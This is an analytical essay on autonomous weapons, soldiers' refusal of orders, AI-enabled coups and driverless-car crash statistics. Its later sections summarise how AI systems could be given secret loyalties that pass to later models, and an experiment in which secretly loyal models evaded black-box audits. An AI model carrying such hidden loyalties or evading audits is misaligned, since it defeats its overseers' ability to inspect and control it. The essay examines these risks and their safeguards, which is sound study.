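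The FAA calculated its accident rates per aircraft, not per hour flown, so aircraft that flew more would appear more dangerous. The comparison also can't show how much a second pilot helps, because both groups had one pilot. The aircraft in the safer group were models that the FAA had approved for one pilot, some of them much newer designs. The difference could therefore come from better cockpits, which would partly support the airliner makers, or from the poor training and checking that the review uncovered. Separating these explanations would require accident rates per hour for the same models with one pilot and with two, which the notice does not contain.

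## Weapons that select their own targets, 2009 to 2026

An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Navies have used a few for decades as a last defence. The American Phalanx gun, for example, can find, track and shoot at incoming missiles by itself. In his 2009 book *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots*, Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, argued for robots that could decide when to shoot at people, because he thought they could eventually kill fewer civilians than soldiers do. Unlike automation in an airliner, which is meant to keep everyone alive, a reliable robot of this kind would have to tell the people it should kill from those it should spare.

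### Arkin's case

In 2010, Arkin wrote in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* that robots would never behave perfectly in battle but could behave better than soldiers. His first reason was that a robot has no need to protect itself. A soldier who cannot tell whether a man in a doorway has a gun may shoot because he could be killed if he waits. A robot can wait, because the army would lose only a machine if the man shot it.

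A robot also feels no fear, anger or fatigue. It could carry sensors that outperform human eyes and ears, and combine reports from many places faster than a person could. It could avoid "scenario fulfilment", in which people under stress fit new information to what they already believe. A robot working alongside soldiers could also record and report abuses, which might deter some of them.

Arkin's main evidence about soldiers came from a survey of American troops in Iraq, which the US Army Surgeon General's office published in 2006:

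| Answer | Soldiers | Marines |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed that noncombatants deserve dignity and respect | 47% | 38% |
| Would report a comrade for needlessly damaging private property | 43% | 30% |
| Did not agree that they would report a comrade for injuring or killing an innocent noncombatant | 45% | 60% |
| Had faced ethical situations in which they did not know how to respond | 28% | 31% |

About 10 per cent of respondents said they had mistreated noncombatants, and 17 per cent thought troops should treat all noncombatants as insurgents. Well over a third would allow torture to save a comrade or obtain important information. Respondents with high levels of anger were nearly twice as likely to have mistreated someone.

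The link with anger supports Arkin's view that emotion causes abuses. But the survey counted needless damage to property and hitting or kicking people as mistreatment. It did not measure how often troops killed civilians unlawfully, which is the rate a robot would have to improve on. The answers about reporting comrades are good evidence for his idea of a robot observer, but an unarmed robot could monitor the soldiers, as the ground-proximity alarm monitors airline pilots.

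Arkin also listed explanations for war crimes. Revenge, frustration and immaturity concern the soldier's state of mind, and a robot would lack them. Unclear orders and pressure for a high body count come from commanders, who could make the same demands of a robot.

### The ethical governor

Arkin's protection against bad orders was a piece of software called the ethical governor, after the device that stops a steam engine from running too fast. It sat between the software that proposed an attack and the weapon itself, and worked roughly as follows:

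1. The robot's control software proposes firing at a target.
2. The governor collects what the sensors and intelligence reports indicate about the target and its surroundings.
3. It compares the proposal with prohibitions taken from the laws of war. One violation blocks the shot.
4. It checks whether the robot's orders and rules of engagement positively require this attack. If they don't, it blocks the shot even though nothing forbids it.
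5. It estimates the harm to civilians and looks for the weapon and firing position that would do the least. If even the best option would do too much harm for the target's military value, it blocks the shot.

The robot therefore holds its fire by default. Arkin's team tried a prototype in computer simulations. One simulation recreated a real incident from 2006, when an American drone found a large group of Taliban fighters in an Afghan cemetery and commanders decided not to attack. The simulated governor also held fire.

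Two other programs supported the governor. One required an operator to accept responsibility for the mission before it began. The other imitated guilt by restricting the robot's weapons if an attack did more damage than the robot had predicted. If the simulated guilt rose high enough, the program would disable all the weapons.

A robot with a working governor would refuse unlawful orders. Arkin acknowledged that armies might not want to give robots the right to refuse. An army that controls the software could also remove that right, and with it the check on rulers that soldiers can provide by refusing orders. The governor also depends on an accurate description of the scene. A rule against shooting civilians would not protect a farmer whom the robot had labelled a fighter, and Arkin listed telling civilians from fighters among the "daunting problems remaining".

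A few years later, *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant* stated the reliability claim in a very strong form, calling being human "the weakest point in the kill chain", the series of steps from finding a target to hitting it. But Arkin also set further limits on his claim. He wanted robots used only in narrow situations and alongside soldiers, and he expected success "not soon and not easily". He supported a moratorium until the weapons met international standards, though he opposed calls for an outright ban as premature.

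He also had wars between states in mind, not the counterinsurgency campaigns of the time. But his survey evidence came from one of those campaigns, in which American troops were fighting people who dressed like civilians. The evidence of abuse was therefore strongest for the kind of war in which he thought robots were least ready to fight.

### Heller's idealised soldier

In 2023 Kevin Jon Heller, a professor of international law at the University of Copenhagen, accused Arkin's critics in *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* of comparing machines with soldiers who don't exist. He discussed a Human Rights Watch example in which a soldier meets a frightened mother whose children are pointing toy guns at him. Human Rights Watch argued that a person would understand it was a game. In Heller's version, the boys are fifteen and the soldier is a terrified recruit who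 has not slept for 36 hours, has recently seen a friend killed, and may well shoot.

Heller supported this with experiments and military studies:

- In a test that simulated combat, a quarter of 2,000 soldiers fell below the army's lowest passing standard for marksmanship, 23 hits out of 40.
- Among severely sleep-deprived Norwegian cadets, 59 per cent were willing to obey an order to shoot at people whom nobody had positively identified as combatants.
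- American cadets more often mistook tools for guns after seeing pictures of Middle Eastern men in traditional clothing.
- Operators of the Patriot air defence system judged the same aircraft differently depending on the order in which they received the same information.

He also cited the American drone strike in Kabul in August 2021 that killed ten civilians, seven of them children. The military expected a suicide attack in a car of the same make and model, and the drone's operators overlooked signs that contradicted this. Because they controlled the drone remotely, the operators were in no danger and had no need to defend themselves. This was one of the benefits Arkin wanted, but it did not prevent the mistake.

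Heller is right that the fair comparison is with real soldiers, but he idealises the weapons as much as his opponents idealise soldiers. He compares documented human failings with weapons he expects to comply with the law better than any soldier once sensors and AI improve. His claim that this is "only a matter of time" is a forecast, and nobody has measured such a weapon's error rate in combat.

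Heller also argues that an autonomous weapon does not really decide anything, because it carries out targeting rules that people gave it beforehand. This creates a difficulty for him, since if he is right, those people's prejudices can become designer errors. A rule or a set of training pictures that associates robes with guns would affect every weapon that used it.

### Four replies

Noel Sharkey, a British computer scientist, attacked the assumption that better sensors would let robots recognise civilians. Heller quotes him as arguing that where fighters wear no uniform, a soldier must work out people's intentions, and that people understand one another in a way that machines cannot. In *The Evitability of Autonomous Robot Warfare* (2012), Sharkey added that the law contains no definition of a civilian that programmers can use. The 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions defines a civilian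 as someone who is not a combatant, which does not specify what a computer should look for.

Heller answers that identifying combatants and recognising surrender are often just object recognition, which computers do well. He also points out that bomber and artillery crews never see the people they kill, so they cannot read anyone's intentions. His argument is convincing for tanks and warships, but Sharkey's is stronger for a city full of armed men without uniforms. An enemy who learned how the software identified targets would also disguise himself accordingly, a problem David Parnas had raised about missile defence in 1985. Arkin concedes much of Sharkey's point by restricting himself to narrow situations.

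The philosopher Robert Sparrow has a different objection, which would apply even to a robot that never shot the wrong person. In *Robots and Respect* (2016), he argued that the rules of war require fighters to respect their enemies' humanity, and that autonomous weapons violate this requirement. Heller replies that people still choose whom to kill when they set a weapon's targeting rules, and that critics have a romantic picture of war in which killers and victims meet face to face. Accident statistics could not settle this dispute, so a government could accept all of Arkin's predictions about civilian deaths and still reasonably reject the weapons.

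Ryan Tonkens, also a philosopher, questioned the governor's design in *The Case Against Robotic Warfare* (2012). He agreed that anyone who built such robots should make them behave ethically, but denied that following the laws of war and the rules of engagement was enough. A lawful attack can still be wrong, for example if it is cruel and achieves almost nothing. Arkin could answer that most soldiers don't meet Tonkens's standard either. That reply works if the aim is to break fewer laws, but in his titles and much of his language Arkin promised ethical robots.

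Paul Scharre, a former soldier, had led the drafting of the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons. In *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016), he warned that a faulty weapon might keep attacking the wrong targets until it ran out of ammunition. Other weapons of the same type could have the same fault and fail at the same time, before anyone could stop them, whereas different soldiers make different mistakes.

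Averages can hide this danger, as an invented example shows. Suppose 1,000 soldiers each have a 1 in 100 chance of wrongly killing one person during a campaign. There will be about ten such deaths, and almost certainly fewer than 25. Now suppose 1,000 robots share a program with a 1 in 200 chance of containing a fault that makes each robot wrongly kill one person. The average is five deaths, half the soldiers' figure, but 199 campaigns in 200 would have no wrongful deaths and the other would have 1,000. On average, the robots would meet Arkin's standard of outperforming soldiers, and a general who had seen ten of their campaigns would probably have seen no wrongful deaths.

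### The USS *Vincennes*, 1988

Both Arkin and Heller cite the shooting down of Iran Air Flight 655 as an example of human failure. On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when the Airbus took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iran's air force also used. About seven minutes later the cruiser fired two missiles at the plane, killing all 290 people on board.

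The ship's Aegis combat system had sound data. The navy's inquiry, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, found that the system's recordings showed the aircraft climbing and transmitting a civilian code. Crew members nevertheless told the captain that it was descending towards the ship and had transmitted a military code. The inquiry blamed stress and scenario fulfilment. The crew were expecting an attack and had heard that Iranian F-14 fighters were at Bandar Abbas.

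Heller cites an analysis that attributes the mistake to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. Crew members suggested more than once that the aircraft might be civilian, but the captain kept to his first assumption. Arkin explains the mistake in much the same way.

The aircraft's design contributed to the accident. The large screens in front of the captain did not display altitude, so the crew had to read successive figures from a smaller display to work out whether the aircraft was climbing. This was an error by the designers, like the Airbus panel at Strasbourg that made an angle of descent look like a speed.

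A computer could probably have prevented the shooting by comparing the crew's reports with its own recordings and warning the captain that they did not match, which is a reason to have machines check crews' reports. Whether Aegis would have held fire on its own depends on the rules its designers had given it. The aircraft was approaching a warship during a battle and had not answered radio warnings, and a designer might have treated that as sufficient reason to shoot. The captain of a nearby American frigate, the *Sides*, was also watching the aircraft and judged that it was not a threat.

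### The Patriot shootings, 2003

On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado returning from a mission and killed its two crew. Patriot is an American air defence system that can detect, classify and fire at aircraft and missiles with little or no human help. The error started with the system's software, which classified the jet as a missile that homes in on radars, and the battery received no signal identifying the jet as friendly.

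The battery's crew had about a minute to decide. The British inquiry of 2004 found that the army had trained them to react quickly and trust the system. Equipment that would have fully connected the battery to its headquarters had not arrived, so the crew knew little about what else was in the sky. Unlike NORAD's officers in 1979 and 1980, who could telephone someone with a separate source of data, the Patriot crew had little to check the computer's answer against. In experiments on automation bias, people have followed wrong advice even when the right answer was on the same screen.

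On 2 April another battery shot down an American F/A-18 and killed its pilot. This time the system had falsely detected a ballistic missile. In *Army of None* (2018), Scharre writes that the officer in charge had told the crew to ready the launchers but had not ordered anyone to fire. The system was in automatic mode, so it fired once the launchers were ready. If that account is right, mode confusion, already a problem in cockpits in the 1990s, contributed to the shooting.

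In a 2005 review of Patriot's performance, the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, criticised the system's largely automatic operation, which suited heavy missile attacks but not a sky full of friendly aircraft. Those aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties during the Iraq campaign, while Patriot engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles. If the software had mistaken only one sortie in 10,000 for a missile, about four of its 13 missile reports, or nearly a third, would have been friendly aircraft. A classifier that is right about aircraft 99.99 per cent of the time can still be a poor reason to fire when almost everything in the sky is friendly. Heller describes soldiers who ignore how common harmless cases are, but designers and commanders can make the same mistake.

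Flight 655 might have been saved if the *Vincennes* crew had not misread the situation. The Patriot's computer had already classified the Tornado as a target, so removing the Patriot crew would not have saved the plane. The two cases show that both people and machines can fail at choosing targets, but not which are more reliable. They also show that a person who has been told to trust the machine adds very little protection.

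### Ukraine and Gaza

The war in Ukraine has produced many claims about autonomous weapons but few confirmed attacks by them. Heller reports that Russia's Lancet and Ukraine's Punisher drones can attack without human intervention, but adds that people normally supervise their missions and that it is unclear whether either side has used them fully autonomously.

The evidence is better for terminal guidance, in which a pilot chooses the target and software steers the drone on its final approach. This helps because jamming often cuts the radio link just before a strike. In *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (2025), Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, reports that drones that can finish the approach alone hit their targets 70 to 80 per cent of the time, compared with 10 to 20 per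 cent for drones under manual control. These are estimates from a war zone, not the results of a controlled trial, but even half that improvement would be large. It is the clearest success for automation in this field, though it is not evidence that software can select targets, since a person had already done so.

In August 2026, ICTJ's news report *UN and Red Cross Step Up Call for International Rules* (2026) noted that neither the United Nations nor the Red Cross had confirmed the use of autonomous weapons on the battlefield. The same month, ICRC's *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) called these weapons "already a reality". The Red Cross defines them as weapons that select targets and apply force to them without human intervention. Defensive guns such as Phalanx fit that definition, so the two statements may differ partly because they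 were counting different weapons. It is also hard to prove after a strike that nobody approved it, because a drone's wreckage looks the same either way.

AI-assisted targeting leaves the attack to people but lets software suggest whom to attack. In April 2024 the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham reported in *+972 Magazine* that the Israeli army had used a system called Lavender to identify suspected militants in Gaza. His sources, six Israeli intelligence officers, said Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 people and the army knew the system was wrong in about 10 per cent of cases. Some said they had spent about 20 seconds on each name, mainly to confirm that the target was a man. The army denied using AI to identify terrorists. It described the system as a database that helped analysts cross-check intelligence, and said analysts had to examine each target independently.

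If the officers' account is accurate, there was a human in the loop, but one person could approve 180 targets an hour. The check they described could catch a woman the software had marked by mistake, but not a man it had wrongly marked because of his name or friends. Nobody outside the army has been able to compare the system's error rate with that of analysts working without it, so the case supports criticism of the checking more than any conclusion about the software.

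### American policy and the Anthropic dispute

The Pentagon issued its rule on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, in 2012 and reissued it in January 2023. The 2023 version requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not define "appropriate" or require a person to approve each attack. Senior officials must review most new autonomous weapons before development and again before the armed forces receive them, and developers must test the weapons in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. Defensive systems such as Phalanx are exempt from the senior review, and the deputy secretary can waive it in cases of urgent military need. The directive is better described as an approval procedure than as a moratorium, although Arkin thought the original version came close to one. Its strength depends on how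 sceptical the officials are.

In early 2026 Anthropic, which supplied the military with its Claude AI models, wanted assurances that Claude would not be used for fully autonomous weapons, which the directive permits, or for mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon insisted on being free to use Claude for any lawful purpose.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained the company's position in a statement in February. He did not reject autonomous weapons in principle, and wrote that they might prove critical to national defence. He objected that today's most advanced AI systems were "simply not reliable enough" to power them and would put troops and civilians at risk. Anthropic had offered to work with the Pentagon to make these systems more reliable, but according to Amodei the Pentagon had not accepted.

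A manufacturer that calls its own product too unreliable for a job is usually worth listening to, because it is turning down business. But Amodei's statement included no error rates, so outsiders could not tell what standard the models had to meet or how far short they fell.

The government responded by designating Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers who might sabotage or subvert military systems. In August 2026 a federal court in California ruled that one such designation was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. In September an appeals court voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation made under a different law. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explained in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026) that the majority had accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security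 risk. Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case.

Anthropic and the government were worried about different kinds of unreliability, Anthropic about error and the government about the supplier as a possible insider threat. The government's worry is serious for anyone who wants to replace soldiers with software, because a supplier that could alter a model might affect every weapon that ran it, whereas a disloyal soldier controls one rifle. But it does not answer Anthropic's point, because a model from a loyal supplier can still mistake a Tornado jet for a missile.

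### Geneva, November 2026

International talks on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty whose 128 member states decide by consensus. In October 2026, Elmer Schialer, a Peruvian ambassador, proposed negotiations to produce a draft protocol by 2028. That same month, 163 countries voted for a UN resolution on AI weapons, according to *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026). Midway through the convention's review conference in November, the campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding agreement or were open to negotiating one.

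Austria, Brazil, Mexico and four other countries led the push for a binding protocol. According to Jurist, a legal news service, the American delegation preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that existing law already covered the weapons.

Magnus Løvold, who writes about disarmament talks, describes in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026) how supporters of a treaty gave up one term after another through the last night. "Protocol" became "an instrument". At about two in the morning, the draft still proposed to "negotiate" an instrument that included "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both terms, and by half past three "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and the prohibitions had disappeared.

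The conference therefore told a group of government experts to draw up an instrument by consensus in 2027 and 2028, and put off deciding whether it would be binding. Switzerland, which presided, called this a "significant step forward". The ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules. Løvold was more critical, arguing that Russia and the United States had kept a veto over any binding rules under the convention. The text supports that reading, though the consensus rule would also have given them a veto over a treaty negotiation.

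The experts will have to choose between two ways of making the weapons safer. The Red Cross wants "meaningful human control" over the use of force. Heller would replace this with "meaningful human certification", in which people establish that a weapon can comply with the law before anyone uses it. Under human control, supervisors may have a minute to decide and nothing to check the computer's answer against, as the Patriot crew found. Certification depends on tests that anticipate the enemy and the battlefield, and Patriot had passed its tests before it was used among many friendly aircraft. Unless states agree on one or both, each army will continue to set its own acceptable error rate for its weapons.

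## What is lost when soldiers cannot refuse, 2013 to 2026

A weapon that mistakes a farmer for a fighter is dangerous no matter who commands it, but whether a soldier's refusal makes anyone safer depends on what the soldier was ordered to do.

Suppose two governments each give 1,000 orders to use force, and soldiers in both countries refuse 2 per cent of lawful orders and 30 per cent of unlawful ones. The first government gives one unlawful order. Its soldiers refuse about 20 lawful orders and will probably carry out the unlawful one. The second government gives 200 unlawful orders, and its soldiers refuse 60 of those and 16 lawful ones. Replacing the soldiers with the same perfectly obedient machines would mostly help the first country and mostly harm the second. These figures are invented, and they leave out the possibility that the first country will later elect a government like the second's,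 which would then control the machines.

### Warnings from 2012 and 2013

In Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012), Bonnie Docherty argued that robots' lack of emotion, which their supporters counted as an advantage, would remove a protection for civilians. Even "the most hardened troops" can turn on a leader who orders them to fire on their own people. A leader with autonomous weapons would not have to fear a revolt, because robots would not identify with their victims and would have to follow orders.

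The passage gives no examples of troops who turned on a leader. It also assumes that the robots would have to obey. That depends on their design, but an autocrat who wanted robots to use against protesters would have little reason to buy ones that could refuse.

Christof Heyns, a South African law professor who investigated unlawful killings for the UN, took up the argument in a 2013 report to the Human Rights Council. He warned that states could use lethal robots to suppress demonstrations and terrorise their populations. He also repeated a remark by the writer Armin Krishnan that robots do not question their commanders or stage coups. The public loses out if robots do not question their commanders, though an elected government could benefit from forces that do not stage coups.

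Heyns added that soldiers sometimes show more mercy than the law requires. A robot built to meet the legal minimum would never show that extra mercy, even if it always obeyed the law.

### Arkhipov and Hering

The two best-known stories of nuclear refusal are weaker evidence than they seem. On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, American destroyers dropped small explosive charges to force the Soviet submarine B-59, which carried a nuclear torpedo, to the surface. Vadim Orlov, who led a signals intelligence team on board, later recalled that the exhausted captain, Valentin Savitsky, believed war might have started and ordered the crew to prepare the torpedo. By Orlov's account, Savitsky then consulted the political officer and Vasili Arkhipov, the submarine brigade's chief of staff, and decided to surface.

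Other veterans of the mission disputed parts of this account. Arkhipov placed the most dangerous moment after the submarine had surfaced, when an American aircraft fired close by and blinded the officers with its searchlight. The popular version, in which three officers voted and only Arkhipov said no, goes beyond Orlov's account.

Even if Orlov was right, Arkhipov only calmed a colleague who was about to act on his own. He did not refuse an order from above, since Moscow had not ordered the shot. This supports requiring a second person, as the two-person rule does. A machine that fired only on Moscow's command would also have held fire, though one programmed to fire when attacked might not have. Stanislav Petrov, who judged a missile alarm false in 1983, did not disobey an order either.

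In late 1973, while training to launch Minuteman missiles, Major Harold Hering asked how he could know that a launch order had come from a sane president. Crews could check that an order was genuine, but not whether the president was sane when he gave it. The Air Force removed Hering from the course, told him he had no need to know, and discharged him in 1975 for failing to show acceptable qualities of leadership.

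Hering had only asked a question, so he might not have refused an order. His case does show that the Air Force was selecting crews who would not ask such questions. Replacing those crews with a machine removes less of a safeguard than replacing soldiers who feel free to refuse.

### Beijing, 1989, and Seoul, 2024

In May 1989 the Chinese leadership ordered General Xu Qinxian to lead troops of the 38th Army into Beijing, where students were occupying Tiananmen Square. He refused. According to Small Wars Journal's *Leaked Top Secret PLA Court-Martial* (2025), a military court tried him in March 1990 for disobeying a martial law order. A six-hour video of the trial appeared online in November 2025. Human Rights in China's *Trial Transcript of General Xu Qinxian* (2025) reports that one reason he gave was that students and members of the public were mixed together.

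The court sent Xu to prison for five years. The leadership needed a commander, but it could replace the one who refused. The 38th Army went into Beijing under other officers, and its soldiers were among those who shot civilians on the night of 3 June.

The outcome was different in South Korea. President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law on 3 December 2024, and Won (2025) reports in *South Korean Constitutional Court Upholds Impeachment of President Yoon* that he ordered troops to drag lawmakers out of parliament. Few of the troops did much to carry out the order. One colonel testified that he had told reinforcements to wait at a bridge instead of going on to parliament. Within three hours, 190 lawmakers had voted unanimously to end martial law.

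Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* concludes that commanders' refusals probably prevented a greater catastrophe. That is plausible, but citizens and parliamentary staff also blocked the soldiers' way, and the Constitutional Court credited both the citizens' resistance and the soldiers' passive conduct. Much of the soldiers' resistance was delay, which let them avoid carrying out the order without openly defying anyone, and nobody is likely to program a military robot to delay in this way.

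### How often defection decides the outcome

*Why Civil Resistance Works*, by Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan, compares 323 campaigns against governments and occupiers between 1900 and 2006. Nonviolent campaigns succeeded 53 per cent of the time and violent ones 26 per cent. In a 2008 article, Chenoweth and Stephan estimated that nonviolent campaigns were 46 times more likely to succeed if members of the security forces defected.

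The figure of 46 must refer to odds, not probabilities. If a campaign without defections had a 20 per cent chance of success, its odds would be 1 to 4. Multiplying those odds by 46 gives 11.5 to 1, or a 92 per cent chance. That is still a very large difference, but some of it probably arises because soldiers are more willing to change sides when the government already seems to be losing.

Armed forces also decide whether coups succeed. Jonathan Powell and Clayton Thyne counted 457 coup attempts from 1950 to 2010, of which 227 succeeded. Rulers often try to protect themselves by creating rival forces, such as a presidential guard. Erica De Bruin studied security forces in 110 countries and found that rival forces made coup attempts more likely to fail, but that creating a new one raised the risk of an attempt in the following year.

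Soldiers who can refuse an order will not necessarily do so. A forum post, *The duty to disobey (an order to conduct an unlawful nuclear strike)*, reports a 2025 survey of about 800 American troops. Only 9 per cent said they would "obey any order", and 26 per cent mentioned harm to civilians, without prompting, as a reason to disobey. Yet 69 per cent of those asked said they would obey an order to drop a nuclear bomb on a civilian city. Survey answers are a poor guide to what people would do with a crowd in front of them, but these suggest that many soldiers would recognise a general duty to refuse and still obey in a particular case.

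### A coup that needs no supporters

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar turned the old warning about robots into a broader argument about AI in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). In outline, it runs:

1. Even dictators depend on soldiers, officials and workers, who can refuse to cooperate.
2. AI systems that outperform the best human experts, together with capable robots, could do those people's jobs.
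3. Designers could make the replacements openly loyal to one leader. A head of state who is also commander-in-chief could demand this, especially in a crisis, or the designers might just fail to specify whether the law or the leader comes first.
4. The replacements could also be secretly loyal. A company's chief executive could have AI systems insert a hidden loyalty into the next generation of systems, which would pass it on to later ones, including those the military buys.
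5. A few people with sole access to the best AI could instead hack military robots or build their own.
6. One person could therefore stage a coup without persuading anyone to join.

A coup would not require a fully automated army. Davidson and his colleagues point out that a few battalions have been enough for past coups, provided that other forces did not intervene.

Step 1 has good historical support, though Xu's case shows that a ruler can get past some refusals. Steps 2 to 5 are about possible future systems, and the report illustrates them with invented scenarios. Davidson and his colleagues say the capabilities they describe are far beyond those of April 2025. Step 3 needs the least new technology once robot soldiers exist, because an army already expects its equipment to obey. Step 4 requires someone to deceive the company's staff, its auditors and the military's testers for years,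 which would be much harder if people were still doing most of the development work.

They propose different safeguards for different routes to a coup:

| Route | Proposed safeguard |
|---|---|
| Military AI openly loyal to one leader | Nobody commands enough of it to stage a coup; orders pass through several officials, perhaps with a judge's veto |
| Secret loyalty | Several independent suppliers; auditors who can inspect a model's internal workings, training data and code |
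| Hacking | Using AI to find and repair weaknesses before deployment |
| A secretly built force | Government oversight of weapons development |

They also want AI systems to follow the law and to refuse to help insert secret loyalties. The first safeguard in the table, a two-person rule for robot armies, is the most promising because it does not require a robot to judge whether an order is legitimate. Like the original rule, it also makes valid orders easier to block.

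*Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (2026) likens using several suppliers to De Bruin's rival forces, and adds the condition that no single coalition should be able to disable every means of recovery. Three suppliers would not meet this condition if one official could switch off all three.

*Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) reports a test of these audits on models of three sizes that researchers had trained to have a secret loyalty. Auditors who could only question the models seldom detected the loyalty, though they did somewhat better when they knew whom the model was supposed to serve. Checking the training data reliably found the examples that had planted the loyalty. This supports Davidson and his colleagues' demand for access to the data, but a chief executive who controlled the data could withhold those examples.

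### Soldiers who defect for the worse

Soldiers who disobey have also done harm. Powell and Thyne counted 227 successful coups, each of which involved soldiers or other members of the state turning against the government they served. Egypt's army declined to crush the uprising against President Hosni Mubarak in 2011. Two years later it overthrew his elected successor, and security forces killed more than 800 people while clearing one protest camp in Cairo. Soldiers also kill without orders, as when Robert Bales, an American staff sergeant, left his base in Afghanistan one night in March 2012 and murdered 16 civilians.

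An obedient robot would have done none of this on its own initiative. In a country where generals regularly overthrow elected governments, robots that obeyed the civilian leadership could be an improvement, at least until a civilian leader decided to stay in power illegally.

Forethought notes that coups have become less common in recent decades, while concern has grown about elected leaders who remove the limits on their own power. If that continues, obedient machines would reduce the shrinking danger of military coups but increase the growing danger of elected leaders doing this. The tradeoff looks particularly bad in established democracies, where armies rarely attempt coups.

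### Machines that refuse

Designers could try to keep the safeguard by building machines that refuse unlawful orders. Anthropic attempts this with *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which it uses to train its Claude models. The constitution tells Claude to think of itself as one of the "many hands" that illegitimate seizures of power have needed. It says Claude should refuse to help with such seizures, like a soldier refusing to fire on peaceful protesters, even if the request comes from Anthropic.

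But the constitution covers Anthropic's general models, and *Corporations Constitute Intelligence* (2026) objects that it does not govern the models the company supplies to the American military, where the comparison with a soldier matters most. A written instruction also depends on how well the model is trained to follow it, and the secret loyalty experiment shows that a model can pass an outside inspection while serving someone else.

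The American government has concentrated on keeping control. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, issued in June 2026, requires military and intelligence AI to be "steerable, and controllable" and to operate within the law. Companies must not be able to disable such a system or prevent its use, and agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly violate the policy, though they can grant temporary exceptions. Nguyen and Horowitz note in *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* that people largely see the contract rule as a response to the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic.

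The memorandum offers some protection against a supplier who wants to take over the army's machines, but much less against a president who does. It defines the chain of command as serving "a lawful objective", but does not explain what a system should do when an order from the top is unlawful. If a company had trained its model to refuse such an order, the refusal could count either as obeying the law or as the company preventing the model's use.

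### Who decides when to refuse

Lawyers have not settled this question for human soldiers. In *Reforming Military Obedience* (Opinio Juris, 2026), Ellen Nohle argues that soldiers should have an enforceable legal right to refuse orders that break constitutional or international limits on force. She doubts this would weaken an army, because soldiers fight mainly out of regard for their comrades and superiors, and people tend to obey too much rather than too little.

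Smith, criticising Parsons in Lawfare, accepts that soldiers should refuse to launch a coup or shoot peaceful protesters, but warns that refusal can turn into a veto over policy. He asks whether generals should have refused to invade Iraq because they read the Constitution differently. Parsons replies in Lawfare that soldiers should refuse only passively and accept their punishment, and admits that permitting any disobedience could have catastrophic results. *The Military Officer's Oath to Disobey Lawful but Unethical Orders* (Braver, 2026) describes a harder case, in which an officer's professional code seems to demand both obedience and refusal.

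Parsons's safeguard does not carry over to machines. The prospect of prison discourages a soldier from refusing lightly, as it presumably did in Xu's case, but a robot has nothing comparable to lose. Designers would have to set the threshold for refusal in advance. Forethought lists as open questions which laws an AI should follow and how it should decide that an action would probably break them. In a constitutional crisis, the president and the courts may give opposite answers about whether an action is legal.

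*Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines* (2026) argues that people must have the last word in at least some situations, and that checking every command would slow a machine down. An override lets people correct a robot that wrongly refuses to defend a town. But if the president holds the override, the robot's refusal gives no protection against the president. If a court holds it, the robot may have to wait for a ruling during an attack.

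Anthropic limits the risk by preferring that Claude raise concerns or decline a task rather than intervene. Its reasons include that Claude often lacks context, that someone may deceive it to provoke a harmful reaction, and that many copies can repeat the same error. The last two problems are especially serious in an army, because an enemy who learned how to make a lawful order look unlawful could stop every robot running the same program at once.

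## Driverless cars and the figure of 94 per cent, 2015 to 2026

The case for driverless cars is about error, fatigue and drink rather than disobedience, and for years supporters relied on one figure, 94 per cent. In September 2016 the US Department of Transportation wrote in its first policy on automated vehicles that 94 per cent of crashes could be tied to a human choice or error, and that the technology had the potential to deal with most of them. Developers repeatedly presented full automation as a way to cut road deaths drastically, according to Carsifu's *Self-driving cars could only prevent a third of US crashes, study shows*.

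### What the agency counted

The figure comes from *Critical Reasons for Crashes Investigated* (2015), a two-page note from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US federal road safety agency. Between 2005 and 2007 its researchers investigated 5,470 crashes at the scene, a sample representing about 2.2 million. For each crash they normally recorded one "critical reason", the immediate reason for the event that led to the first impact. They assigned it to a driver in 94 per cent of crashes, to a vehicle in 2 per cent and to the road or weather in 2 per cent. In the rest they could not determine the reason.

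The critical reason is often the last failure in a chain. If a driver with worn tyres brakes too late for a pedestrian on an unlit road, an investigator might record the late braking as the critical reason, although a street lamp or new tyres could also have prevented the crash. Santokh Singh, the statistician who wrote the note, therefore warned that a critical reason was not "intended to be interpreted as the cause of the crash", and that assigning it to drivers did not mean blaming them.

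Many readers ignored the warning. Adirondack Daily Enterprise's *Survey* (2019) described the driver as "at fault in 94% of crashes" in its headline, but repeated the agency's definition in the column below. A Maine resident cited the figure to state legislators when arguing against vehicle inspections. But the researchers had mostly looked at the vehicles from the outside, so they could have missed many mechanical faults.

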